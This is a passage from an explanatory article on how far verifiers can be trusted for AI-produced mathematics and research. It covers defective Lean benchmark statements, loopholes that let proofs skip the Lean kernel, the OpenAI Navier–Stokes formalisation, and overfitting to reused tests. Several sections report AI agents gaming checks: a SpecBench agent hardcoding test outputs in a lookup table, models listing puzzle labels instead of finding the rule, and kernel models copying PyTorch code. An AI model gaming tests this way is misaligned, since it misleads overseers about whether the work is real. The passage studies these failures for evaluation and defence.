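where $t$ is a day from 1 to 6. The problem asks on which day $P$ equals 160. The answer is day 2, since $4 - 24 + 180 = 160$. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so it evaluates $4 - 24$ as 0 and gets $P = 180$. The same happens on all six days, because $t^2$ is always smaller than $12t$. The formal statement that $P$ is 160 exactly on day 2 is therefore false, and no agent can prove it.

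Other formalisations leave out a condition, which leaves less to prove if the condition was part of the conclusion. In one exercise, the task is to prove that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow $p$-subgroup for some prime $p$ that divides 312. (A Sylow $p$-subgroup is a largest possible subgroup whose size is a power of $p$.) The Lean version doesn't require $p$ to be prime, so an agent can choose $p = 1$ and use the subgroup that contains only the identity element, which is always normal.

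If the missing condition was a hypothesis, the statement covers more cases and may become false. An olympiad problem asks for a proof that the pairs formed from 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. An early Lean version was false because it did not require the 997 points to be distinct. If they all lie in the same place, there is only one midpoint.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues' main example of a missing hypothesis is an exercise from a linear algebra textbook by Sheldon Axler. Given a linear map on a finite-dimensional vector space, the task is to find a subspace that meets the map's null space only at zero and has the same image as the whole space. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", and Ammanamanchi and colleagues claim that the result then fails. It still holds, because by the axiom of choice the null space of any linear map has a complement, and that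 complement is the required subspace. The formal statement is more general than the exercise but still true, so even people looking for errors can misjudge a statement a few lines long.

Contradictory hypotheses are worse, because anything follows from a contradiction. A problem in the benchmark CombiBench concerns an infinite word of the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period $N$. The formalisation expressed "minimal" by assuming that no number smaller than $N$ is a period. But 0 is smaller than $N$, and in Lean every word has period 0, because shifting a word by zero places doesn't change it. That contradicts the assumption, so an agent can prove the theorem without any combinatorics. The benchmark's developers have since corrected the statement, which only needed to exclude zero.

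### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for such faults and ran them on five widely used benchmarks. Several of these benchmarks have competing versions, so the audit covered 13 variants.

| Benchmark | Variants | Problems in all variants | Findings | Certified defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
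| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

A certified defect is one that Lean itself can confirm, such as a counterexample to the statement or a contradiction in its hypotheses. (One passage of the paper gives 399 instead of 398.)

The 4,833 findings do not mean that 47 percent of the 10,318 problems are faulty. One statement can produce several findings, and two of the miniF2F variants contain the same statements arranged differently, so their 74 findings appear twice. Most findings are only warnings, for example that a statement contains a subtraction and the program couldn't prove that the result stays above zero. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined 55 such warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that 13 were false alarms.

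The certified defects are more reliable, but more than half come from ProverBench, where the programs flagged 199 uses of axioms. A fault in how its files were written therefore probably accounts for about half of the certified total. But the programs can't compare a formal statement with the original problem, so they miss most cases in which a translator left something out. The true error rate could be higher or lower than any figure calculated from the table.

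To see how defects affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 problems with certified defects. The flawed versions were unprovable, and two proof-writing models solved none of them. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, so the defects had lowered both models' scores.

Corrections can also lower scores. Some statements in ProofNet are easier to prove than the original exercises, and a later version, ProofNet#, repairs them. The provers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested solved a smaller share of the repaired problems.

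The two effects can cancel out, as a test suite's false acceptances and false rejections can, so a plausible score is not evidence that the statements are sound.

### Loopholes around the kernel

A correct statement and a correct kernel are still not enough if the harness counts proofs that the kernel never checked. This happened with a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0:

1. A proof used `apply?`, a command that searches Lean's library for a fact that would complete the current step.
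2. The command filled the step with a placeholder but reported no error.
3. A separate error in the proof made Lean stop before it sent the theorem to the kernel. Lean normally warns that a theorem contains a placeholder, but it stopped too early to do so.
4. Since Lean displayed no error, the proof appeared to have passed.

At least three proofs that DeepSeek claimed for its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. The kernel never received these theorems, so it did not make a mistake. Three proofs make little difference to a score, but training that rewards such proofs could make them much more common.

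Added axioms are another loophole. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so if a problem file declares the desired theorem as an axiom, an agent can solve the problem by citing it. Benchmark developers often create a similar loophole by accident when they write `sorry`, Lean's usual placeholder, where the proof should go, because Lean then lets later code cite the unproved theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend `proof_wanted` instead, which records a statement without letting later code cite it.

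Lean's `native_decide` proves a claim by compiling a program and accepting its output. This is fast, but the proof then depends on Lean's whole compiler as well as its kernel. Compiler bugs have allowed proofs of false statements, from which anything can be proved.

To close such loopholes, the Lean community released Comparator, which Epoch AI uses for FrontierMath Erdős. It forbids `native_decide` and added axioms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it doesn't address the `apply?` bug, but Epoch AI replays the finished proof through the kernel, which should expose a theorem that the kernel never checked. No version of Comparator can detect an error in a benchmark's own statement, because it uses that statement as its reference.

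### The wrong version of an Erdős problem

In 2025, Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of problem 124 on the website that catalogues Erdős's problems. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who cite an account by Boris Alexeev, this version was weaker than the one Erdős intended. Nobody noticed the error in the formalisation until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

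The proof was valid, and Aristotle didn't tamper with anything, but it would be wrong to report the result as a solution to Erdős's question. Alexeev's work also uncovered errors in other formal statements, including a missing hypothesis in problem 56 and a condition on the wrong variable in problem 480.

An unexpectedly short proof of a famous problem is therefore a good reason to reread the formal statement. Proof-writing agents can help find bad formalisations this way if someone examines their easy successes as carefully as their failures.

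### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the velocity becomes infinite. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that a singularity can form. The announcement included a written proof and a Lean formalisation. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the problem as solved, but added that the result was "not without controversy".

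The Clay Institute's specification of the Navier-Stokes problem has four versions. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have proved the two that amount to a disproof, which Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* identifies as statements C and D. Both allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. In OpenAI's example, the fluid starts at rest, so without the force it would never move. If the proof is right, it meets the official specification but doesn't settle whether a fluid can develop a singularity without an outside force.

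A proof checker also cannot show how independently the system found the proof. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its public release. But according to The Pioneer, the company could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

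### Does the Lean proof verify the written proof?

Press reports treated the formalisation as proof that the written argument was right. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* says that Lean "effectively guarantees its correctness".

In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) explain why a written proof can be wrong even if Lean accepts an agent's translation of it. When an agent turns a written proof into Lean code, it usually keeps revising the code until Lean accepts it. If the written proof contains an error, the agent has to depart from the proof to succeed.

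They demonstrate this with the claim that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof based on the incorrect factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which gives −1 instead of 1 at $x = 0$. Astra returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The claim is true, but the Lean proof does not verify the argument that Astra was supposed to translate.

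Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, although they don't claim that the written version contains an error. One difference concerns the equation $N\varphi = F$, in which $N$ is a derivative in a fixed direction, $F$ is a given function and $\varphi$ is the solution. Both versions limit how large the solution and its derivatives can be:

$$\text{written proof: } \|\varphi\|_{C^m} \le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}, \qquad \text{Lean: } \|\varphi\|_{C^m} \le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}.$$

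Here $\|F\|_{C^r}$ is the largest size that $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$ reaches, and $C_m$ and $K_m$ are constants. The written proof needs four more derivatives of $F$ than it controls in the solution, while the Lean proof needs five. The Lean estimate is therefore weaker and does not establish the written one.

This difference is probably harmless. The written proof splits $F$ into waves with frequencies $k$. Taking $m$ derivatives of the solution multiplies a wave's size by up to about $|k|^m$, and solving the equation multiplies it by up to another $|k|$. Bounds on $m+4$ derivatives of $F$ reduce the size by a factor of $|k|^{m+4}$, which leaves $|k|^{-3}$. The sum of these terms over all frequencies is finite in two dimensions, so the written estimate looks sound too. The Lean proof uses a fifth extra derivative, which exists because $F$ is smooth.

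The second difference is harder to assess. It is in the proof that two solutions with the same starting conditions must be identical. The Lean bound includes a measure of how quickly the difference between the solutions varies in space, but the written bound does not. The Lean proof also uses a different argument to reach its bound, and neither bound can easily replace the other.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true, which is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down. A mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the written proof can be less sure of it, because Lean may have checked a different lemma.

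They also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. A text might define a number as the smallest $n$ for which a certain equation has no solution, and there is no general method for deciding whether such an $n$ exists. No such $n$ exists for the equation $x_1 + x_2 = n$ in natural numbers, because $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$ is always a solution. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so a translation that uses this function will compile and prove facts about 0, even though the text failed to define a number.

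This theorem covers every possible text, so we can't infer from it how often agents mistranslate ordinary papers. A careful translator could also require a proof that the number exists before using it. It might then leave some translations unfinished, but it would avoid this kind of mistranslation.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a written proof by dividing it into small steps and formalising those that look suspicious. The system counts Lean's verdict as strong evidence only if the formal step appears to have the same meaning as the written one. On 350 olympiad problems, it correctly located the first error, or recognised that there was none, 81.4 percent of the time. The same language model did so 72.3 percent of the time when it judged the proofs directly. A model still decides whether each translation is faithful, so the method doesn't provide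 an exact check.

### A true theorem that teaches little

By late September 2026, mathematicians believed the Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). But they were struggling to learn anything from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who had worked on AlphaEvolve's 67 problems, said "the paper is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field.

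For many mathematicians, understanding is the target, and a solved problem is only evidence of it. In a statement quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, 25 Fields Medal winners call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Free Press Journal reports that Terence Tao had hoped AI would serve mathematicians as a microscope serves biologists, but worried that companies were using it to produce answers without insight.

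Others have good reason to value the answer itself. Once someone proves that the equations can break down, researchers can stop trying to prove the opposite, and people may later find new methods in the manuscript. But a count of solved problems would rise by one on the day of the announcement, whether or not anyone ever understood the proof.

The same issue arose on a larger scale when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October. Even for the minority of solutions that came with machine-checkable code, someone has to check that the formal statements match the original problems.

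### How hard is it to read a statement?

Defenders of formal proof can reply that people only have to read the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Anthropic's formal proof takes 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody could check that by hand, but a mathematician who knows a little Lean can read the statement in a minute.

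Jana and colleagues cite an expert review of that formalisation, which found that Claude had repaired individual proofs well but written poor definitions. Poor definitions make the code harder to reuse, but they don't cast doubt on the theorem if its statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, because a definition used only inside the proof can't change what the statement means.

A statement is much harder to read when it depends on specialised definitions, because each definition may rely on several others that the reader also has to understand. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, formalised part of the theory of machine learning with the help of Claude. One of their definitions covers functions whose square and whose derivative's square both have a finite average when the input is a normally distributed random number. This looks like the usual textbook condition, but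 Lean's derivative function returns 0 wherever no derivative exists.

A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the origin therefore satisfies the formal definition, and Lean gives its derivative as 0 everywhere. One theorem in the same project bounds a function's variance by the average square of its derivative. The jump has a variance of one quarter, so if the theorem covered every function that meets the definition, it would imply that one quarter is at most zero. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by requiring differentiability separately in their theorems. A reader who didn't know about Lean's default value could easily miss why that condition matters.

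Definitions in an established library are safer because many people have used them and proved theorems about them, and would probably have noticed a serious mistake. New definitions that an agent writes for a research paper have no such history. Jana and colleagues report that on ShadowBench, a set of research-level statements, the best agent's code compiled for 61.8 percent of the statements but matched the intended meaning for only 11.2 percent. More than four in five of the formalisations that Lean accepted therefore had the wrong meaning.

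In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, with other AI systems doing most of the checks on meaning. Lean users soon disputed this. Meta had reported that 56 percent of the target statements in one book were done, but Jack McCarthy, who examined them, could not find one without a fatal error. Bastounis and colleagues quote his criticism and two others, but no reply from Meta.

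Language models can help human readers, but they raise many false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for six kinds of error in 92 problems, it found 87 percent of the known errors, but only 30 percent of its reports were correct. It did worst on mistranslations, where every condition is present but the formal statement means something different.

A reader can also test a statement by trying to prove its negation or derive a contradiction from its hypotheses, or by checking simple cases. These tests would have exposed the coinciding points in the olympiad problem and the zero period in CombiBench, but they wouldn't reveal that a true and interesting theorem differs from the one its author meant.

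### A health score that measured cost

Outside mathematics, a correct measurement can also be the wrong target. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offered extra care. The algorithm scored patients by the predicted cost of their future care.

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But among patients with the same score, the Black patients were considerably sicker. The health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so their lower costs did not mean they were healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

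An audit of the bills would not have revealed the problem, because the costs were real. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved it either. The algorithm's developers had to predict something closer to the need for care, such as how many chronic illnesses a patient would have.

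## When does an honest score reflect overfitting to the test?

A score can mislead even if the checker is sound, the target is right and nobody breaks a rule. An agent that tries many variants on the same finite test and keeps the best one overfits to the test, because it selects partly for luck with those particular questions. A developer who publishes the best of several private versions does this on a small scale, but a research agent can make thousands of such comparisons in one run.

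### The best of many variants

A test is a sample of the questions it could have contained. If a model can answer 80 percent of all such questions, its score on 1,000 of them has a standard error of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.013,$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 variants, each with a true accuracy of 80 percent and with independent errors on the test. The best of them will score about 84 percent. On a fresh test, it would fall back to about 80.

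For $n$ variants with normally distributed errors, the expected inflation of the best score is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}.$$

The proof is short. Let $M$ be the largest of the errors $X_1,\dots,X_n$. For any $t>0$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \le \mathbb{E}[e^{tM}] \le \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[e^{tX_i}] = n\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first inequality holds because the exponential function is convex, and the second because the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}[M] \le \ln n/t + t\sigma^2/2$, and choosing $t=\sqrt{2\ln n}/\sigma$ gives the bound.

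Correlation between the variants' errors reduces the inflation. If any two errors have correlation $\rho$, part of each error is common to all the variants and favors none of them. The inflation comes only from the rest, so it is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At 80 percent accuracy, a correlation of 0.9 means that one variant is right and the other wrong on only about 32 of the 1,000 questions, which is plausible for small edits to one program.

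| Variants tried | Inflation if independent | Inflation if correlation is 0.9 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 1.0 points | 3.8 points |
| 1,000 | 4.1 points | 1.3 points | 4.7 points |
| 10,000 | 4.9 points | 1.5 points | 5.4 points |

With four times as many questions, every figure in the table would halve.

### Searches that learn from their scores

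The bound assumes that the agent fixes its variants before it sees any scores. An agent that adapts to its scores can exceed the bound by a wide margin. Suppose an agent submits answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and sees its exact score each time. It can change one answer at a time and keep each change that raises the score. After about 1,000 submissions, it will have every answer right without knowing anything about the subject.

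Ordinary data analysis can also overfit to held-out data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training rows and 10,000 held-out rows. Each row had 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50 percent. The analyst kept measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier that scored over 63 percent on the held-out rows.

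Each of the 500 measurements matched the held-out labels slightly by chance, and combining them accumulated these small advantages. The inflation was about 26 standard errors. By the bound above, an agent that only picked the best of a fixed list would need more than $10^{146}$ variants for the expected inflation to be that large.

### Ways to protect a reused test

The simplest remedy is a held-out test that played no part in the search. It gives an unbiased score once, but if the agent uses that score to choose its next step, the test becomes part of the search. Replacing it takes new questions, or data that could have been used for training. *MAGNET* (2026), which describes an automated research loop, recommends reserving a separate test set for the final report, but notes that this may be infeasible with small private datasets.

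Dwork and colleagues designed a reusable holdout, which answers many queries while revealing little about the held-out data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus random noise, the analyst sees only the training score. If they differ by more, the analyst sees the holdout score with noise added and loses one unit of a fixed budget. The algorithm stops answering when the budget runs out.

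An analyst whose models don't overfit the training data therefore learns almost nothing about the holdout. The analyst can safely make a number of queries that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted queries grows more slowly than the square of that size. On the random data, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting the holdout, and the accuracy it reported was off by at most about 4 points.

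The formal guarantee needs far more data than this simulation used. According to its formula, keeping 1,000 answers within 4 points of the truth with 95 percent probability takes about 11 million held-out items, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings that their proof doesn't cover.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler mechanism for competitions. The leaderboard shows a new, rounded score only when a submission beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. With a margin of one point, the agent that changes one answer at a time learns nothing, because each change moves its score by only a tenth of a point. But a competitor also gets no credit for a real improvement smaller than the margin.

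*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the Ladder needs a number of test items roughly proportional to the number of accounts a participant holds and to the inverse cube of the permitted error. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many items, whereas for a single score on a fresh test it takes four times as many. The number of accounts matters for research agents because a developer can easily run many copies that each receive separate feedback.

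### Why human competitors overfitted so little

Machine-learning researchers reused the same public tests for years, usually without these protections, and overfitted much less than the worst-case theory allows. Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by closely following the original procedures. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) covered CIFAR-10, and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) added ImageNet.

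Accuracy fell on the new images, but the models stayed in almost the same order, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images. If years of tuning had mainly fitted the old images, the best models should have lost much of their lead.

Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found little evidence of substantial overfitting across the more than 100 Kaggle competitions they studied, according to Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Kaggle is a website where competitors see their scores on a public leaderboard, but the final ranking uses separate data.

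Bertran and colleagues review several possible explanations. Competing models often make similar predictions, which reduces the effect of selection. Tests with many possible answers per question are harder to overfit than yes-or-no tests. Researchers also tend to try familiar methods that they can describe in a few words, which leaves little room for details of individual test questions. None of these explanations is guaranteed to apply to an agent that searches without human habits.

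### Do research agents overfit a fixed validation set?

An automated research loop can run far more experiments than a human team. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Andrej Karpathy's AutoResearch, in which an agent edits a language model's training script, runs it for about five minutes and checks the validation loss, which measures the model's prediction errors on text outside its training set. The agent keeps the edit if the loss falls and reverses it otherwise. At about five minutes per experiment, one copy could run about 2,000 experiments a week.

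A small fall in loss on one set of text may be luck, although the *Guide* credits the method's success to its unambiguous signal, since the loss either falls or does not. According to *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), community reports on scaling up the loop describe its main weakness as Goodhart's law, in which optimizing for the validation metric makes it a less reliable measure of progress.

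*Beneath the Diff* (2026) sets up a test for overfitting with a language model of about 124 million parameters. The agent optimises validation loss on one collection of web text, and separate audits measure the model on two other text collections. A general improvement should carry over to both. If a change doesn't carry over, it may reflect overfitting, or it may be a real improvement only for the first kind of text. A second held-out sample of the first kind would distinguish these two cases.

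Bertran and colleagues used such a sample. They gave Claude Opus agents eight machine-learning tasks, including image classification and training a small language model. The agents ran for up to several hundred iterations per task and saw only their validation scores. On all eight tasks, their scores on a hidden holdout stayed close to their validation scores throughout.

Bertran and colleagues then tested whether successful strategies have short descriptions. A language model summarised each improved strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent given only this summary and the training data came within 5 percent of the original validation result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short could hardly have contained the answers to thousands of validation examples.

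In another experiment, the agents learned only whether each model beat the previous best, as in a one-bit version of the Ladder. These agents did at least as well on the holdout as agents that saw full scores.

Limiting the feedback also makes the bound usable for an adaptive search. The first of 50 attempts always counts as an improvement, so there are

$$\binom{49}{6} \approx 14 \text{ million}$$

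ways to place six more improvements among the other 49. The agent's choices depend on the validation data only through this sequence, so its seventh improved model comes from a list of at most 14 million possibilities that did not depend on the validation set. With 5,000 validation items, Bertran and colleagues' basic formula puts that model's true accuracy within 4.7 points of its score. The whole set of guarantees, for all seven improvements, holds with 95 percent probability.

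The agents could overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. Some tasks also had smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the holdout result. Fresh agents working from short summaries could not reproduce any of these 38 results, and they also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64. Failure to reproduce a result from a short summary could be a warning sign of overfitting.

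These results are encouraging, but selection alone could cause only limited overfitting in the ordinary runs, whose classification tasks had at least 5,000 validation items. At 80 percent accuracy, choosing the best of 300 fixed variants would inflate its score by at most about 1.9 points, and choosing the best of 30,000 would inflate it by at most about 2.6 points. The experiments do not show what happens when an agent makes thousands of submissions and finds a way to learn about individual items from its scores.

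Results are similar for ordinary automatic tuning of a model's settings. Schneider and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Bertran and colleagues, found that overfitting was common and usually mild, but in some cases the tuned settings were worse than the defaults.

### The gap between validation and test scores on MLE-bench

*MLE-bench* (2024) is a benchmark of 75 Kaggle competitions that agents can enter offline. An agent typically builds many candidate solutions and submits the one with the best validation score. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) compared different ways to search through these candidates. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that choosing the final candidate by test score rather than validation score would have raised the share of runs that earned a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

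This gap does not directly measure overfitting. Choosing by test score also selects candidates that were lucky on the test, so it would do better even if the validation scores were unbiased.

Earlier agents' test results had also worsened during long searches. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced this on 30 of the competitions by letting agents divide the data and report their own scores. They then divided the data once themselves, hid the evaluation labels and scored every candidate outside the agent's workspace. They used a tenth of the labelled data to guide the search and another tenth to choose the final candidate.

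The table gives the average percentile rank, where 100 would mean first place among the human competitors:

| Search time | Agents report their own scores | Fixed, hidden evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 24 hours | 56.8 | 71.8 |
| 72 hours | 56.3 | 76.0 |

The paper's text gives somewhat smaller gains, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the earlier decline to noisy evaluation, not memorised data. Their best evidence is that choosing the final candidate with the untouched data worked only marginally better than choosing it with the data used to guide the search. If the agent had heavily overfitted the search data, the difference should have been much larger. They also found cases where a bug in the agent's evaluation code gave a candidate a perfect validation score, so no later candidate could score higher.

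But a candidate that wins because of a lucky data split still has an inflated score. Evaluating every candidate on the same items reduces this problem because it makes their errors more correlated. The new procedure changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change helped. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that true overfitting may become a problem when agents have more computation.

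### Visible and hidden tests in SpecBench

Coding agents often work from a small set of visible tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each visible test checks one feature, while the hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would require both in one query.

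Zhao and colleagues subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible one and call the difference the reward hacking gap. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests. With Claude Code, the gap averaged 43 to 48 points, depending on the search strategy. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

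In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a compiler, which translates source code into a program a computer can run. The agent instead stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search discarded that compiler because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests.

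Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the database gap from 35 to 9 points, but adding more visible tests increased the compiler gap by 25 points.

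Part of this gap comes from a difference in kind between the hidden and visible tests, not from overfitting in the statistical sense. An agent may fail the hidden tests because combining features is harder. Human supervision doesn't remove such gaps. Zhao and colleagues tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built with a standard suite of over 900 programs, under continuous supervision. It passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. In almost all the failures, the compiler accepted invalid programs, which the standard suite did not test for.

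### Tests that rename the inputs

Changing names can reveal memorised test questions and can also expose an answer that fits only the given examples. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the logic puzzles in which trained models listed the label of each example instead of finding the rule. The rule might be that trains with a red car go east, but a model would list train 1 as going east, train 2 as going west, and so on.

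One method checks the same answer twice, once on the original puzzle and once on a logically equivalent version, for example with the trains renamed. A rule about red cars still works after the trains are renamed, but a list of trains by name does not. In controlled training experiments, requiring answers to work on equivalent puzzles eliminated the shortcut of listing trains.

Renaming cannot expose every wrong rule. If every eastbound train in a puzzle happens to be long and also has a red car, a rule based on length passes both checks, and only new trains would reveal the mistake.

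### Why one construction cannot overfit an exact verifier

A single mathematical construction can't overfit an exact verifier, because the claim is only about that object and the verifier checks all of it. For the twelve spheres, the verifier checks all 66 pairwise distances, so the result has no sampling error. The same is true of a formal proof, even if its theorem covers infinitely many cases, because the proof checker verifies every step.

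A general method, by contrast, can overfit even when its scores are exact. Suppose an agent uses 50 example problems to improve a program that packs discs into squares. An exact verifier can confirm that every packing is valid and calculate its score without error. But the agent may have tuned the program to those 50 problems, so the average score can overstate how well the program does on new problems. As with the averaging script, only a proof that covers every input could rule out overfitting entirely.

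An earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, included with SpecBench, shows this happening. Agents optimised programs for ten ALE-Bench problems, such as scheduling and packing. They could see their scores on a limited set of cases, while a larger hidden set measured the real result. In 46.8 percent of the optimisations, the visible score improved but the hidden score did not. That rate is a rough estimate because the study used only ten problems.

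## What can be done where no exact verifier exists?

An exact verifier works only for claims that a finite computation can settle, such as whether a set of spheres fits or whether a formal proof is valid. Most claims in machine-learning research are too broad for this. "This training method works better" covers models and datasets that nobody has tried yet, and "this model is safe" covers every situation in which someone might use it.

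*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) concludes that no general automated procedure can check an agent's possible actions against an explicit description of good actions. It is still possible to prove properties of a particular agent, but such proofs are extremely laborious, and every revision of the software needs a new one.

### A ranking of checks

*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding and colleagues, ranks checks by whether passing guarantees that the claim is true and by how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right.

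| Tier | Check | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| I | Formal proof checker | Theorem proving |
| II | Executable tests | Coding agents |
| III | Physical experiment or simulator | Automated laboratories |
| IV | Citations to sources | Literature reviews |
| V | Proxy reward or learned verifier | Agents that optimise an internal metric |
| VI | Human expert judgement | Work shared between people and AI |
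| VII | Agreement between agents, or logs | Multi-agent systems |
| VIII | A model's own opinion | Model judges |

The tiers apply to individual claims, so one project can have claims in several tiers. A chip-design agent may submit circuit code to a hidden test (Tier II) while a model judges parts of its layout (Tier VIII). Ding and colleagues warn that readers often find a project's other claims more credible because of its best-checked one.

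A mathematical construction, such as an arrangement of spheres, belongs at the top with formal proofs, because an exact check of one finite object guarantees as much as a formal proof does. The survey instead groups searches like FunSearch and AlphaEvolve with executable tests. Experts still have to decide whether the object is new or interesting.

A faster kernel ranks lower because tests compare its output with the original's only on sample inputs (Tier II) and its speed is a physical measurement (Tier III). *Kevin* (2025), which describes training models to write kernels, shows what such tests can miss. Early models often copied the PyTorch code they were supposed to replace, so their output was correct. Stronger models sometimes rewrote only simple operations and left the convolutions, the part worth speeding up, in PyTorch. The researchers then gave no reward to any answer that used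 PyTorch's functional operators.

When a new training method is tested on hidden data, the score is a Tier II check of one model on one dataset. The claim that the method is better in general also covers other models, datasets and budgets. Until other teams have tried the method on some of these, the benchmark is only a proxy (Tier V) for that claim.

An explanation of a model's behaviour might predict that the behaviour will stop if researchers switch off a certain component. They can test this prediction by experiment, but several explanations may predict the same result. The survey similarly notes that when an agent fits an equation to data, a good fit doesn't show that the equation is the true law. Choosing between the explanations takes expert judgement (Tier VI), and if the agent chooses instead, the claim drops to Tier VIII.

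A claim that a model is safe usually rests on benchmarks and expert judgement, which fall in Tiers V and VI. Narrower claims can have stronger support. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), current verifiers can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions in restricted settings such as household robotics, but not plans of 50 to 500 or more actions in open-ended work such as software engineering.

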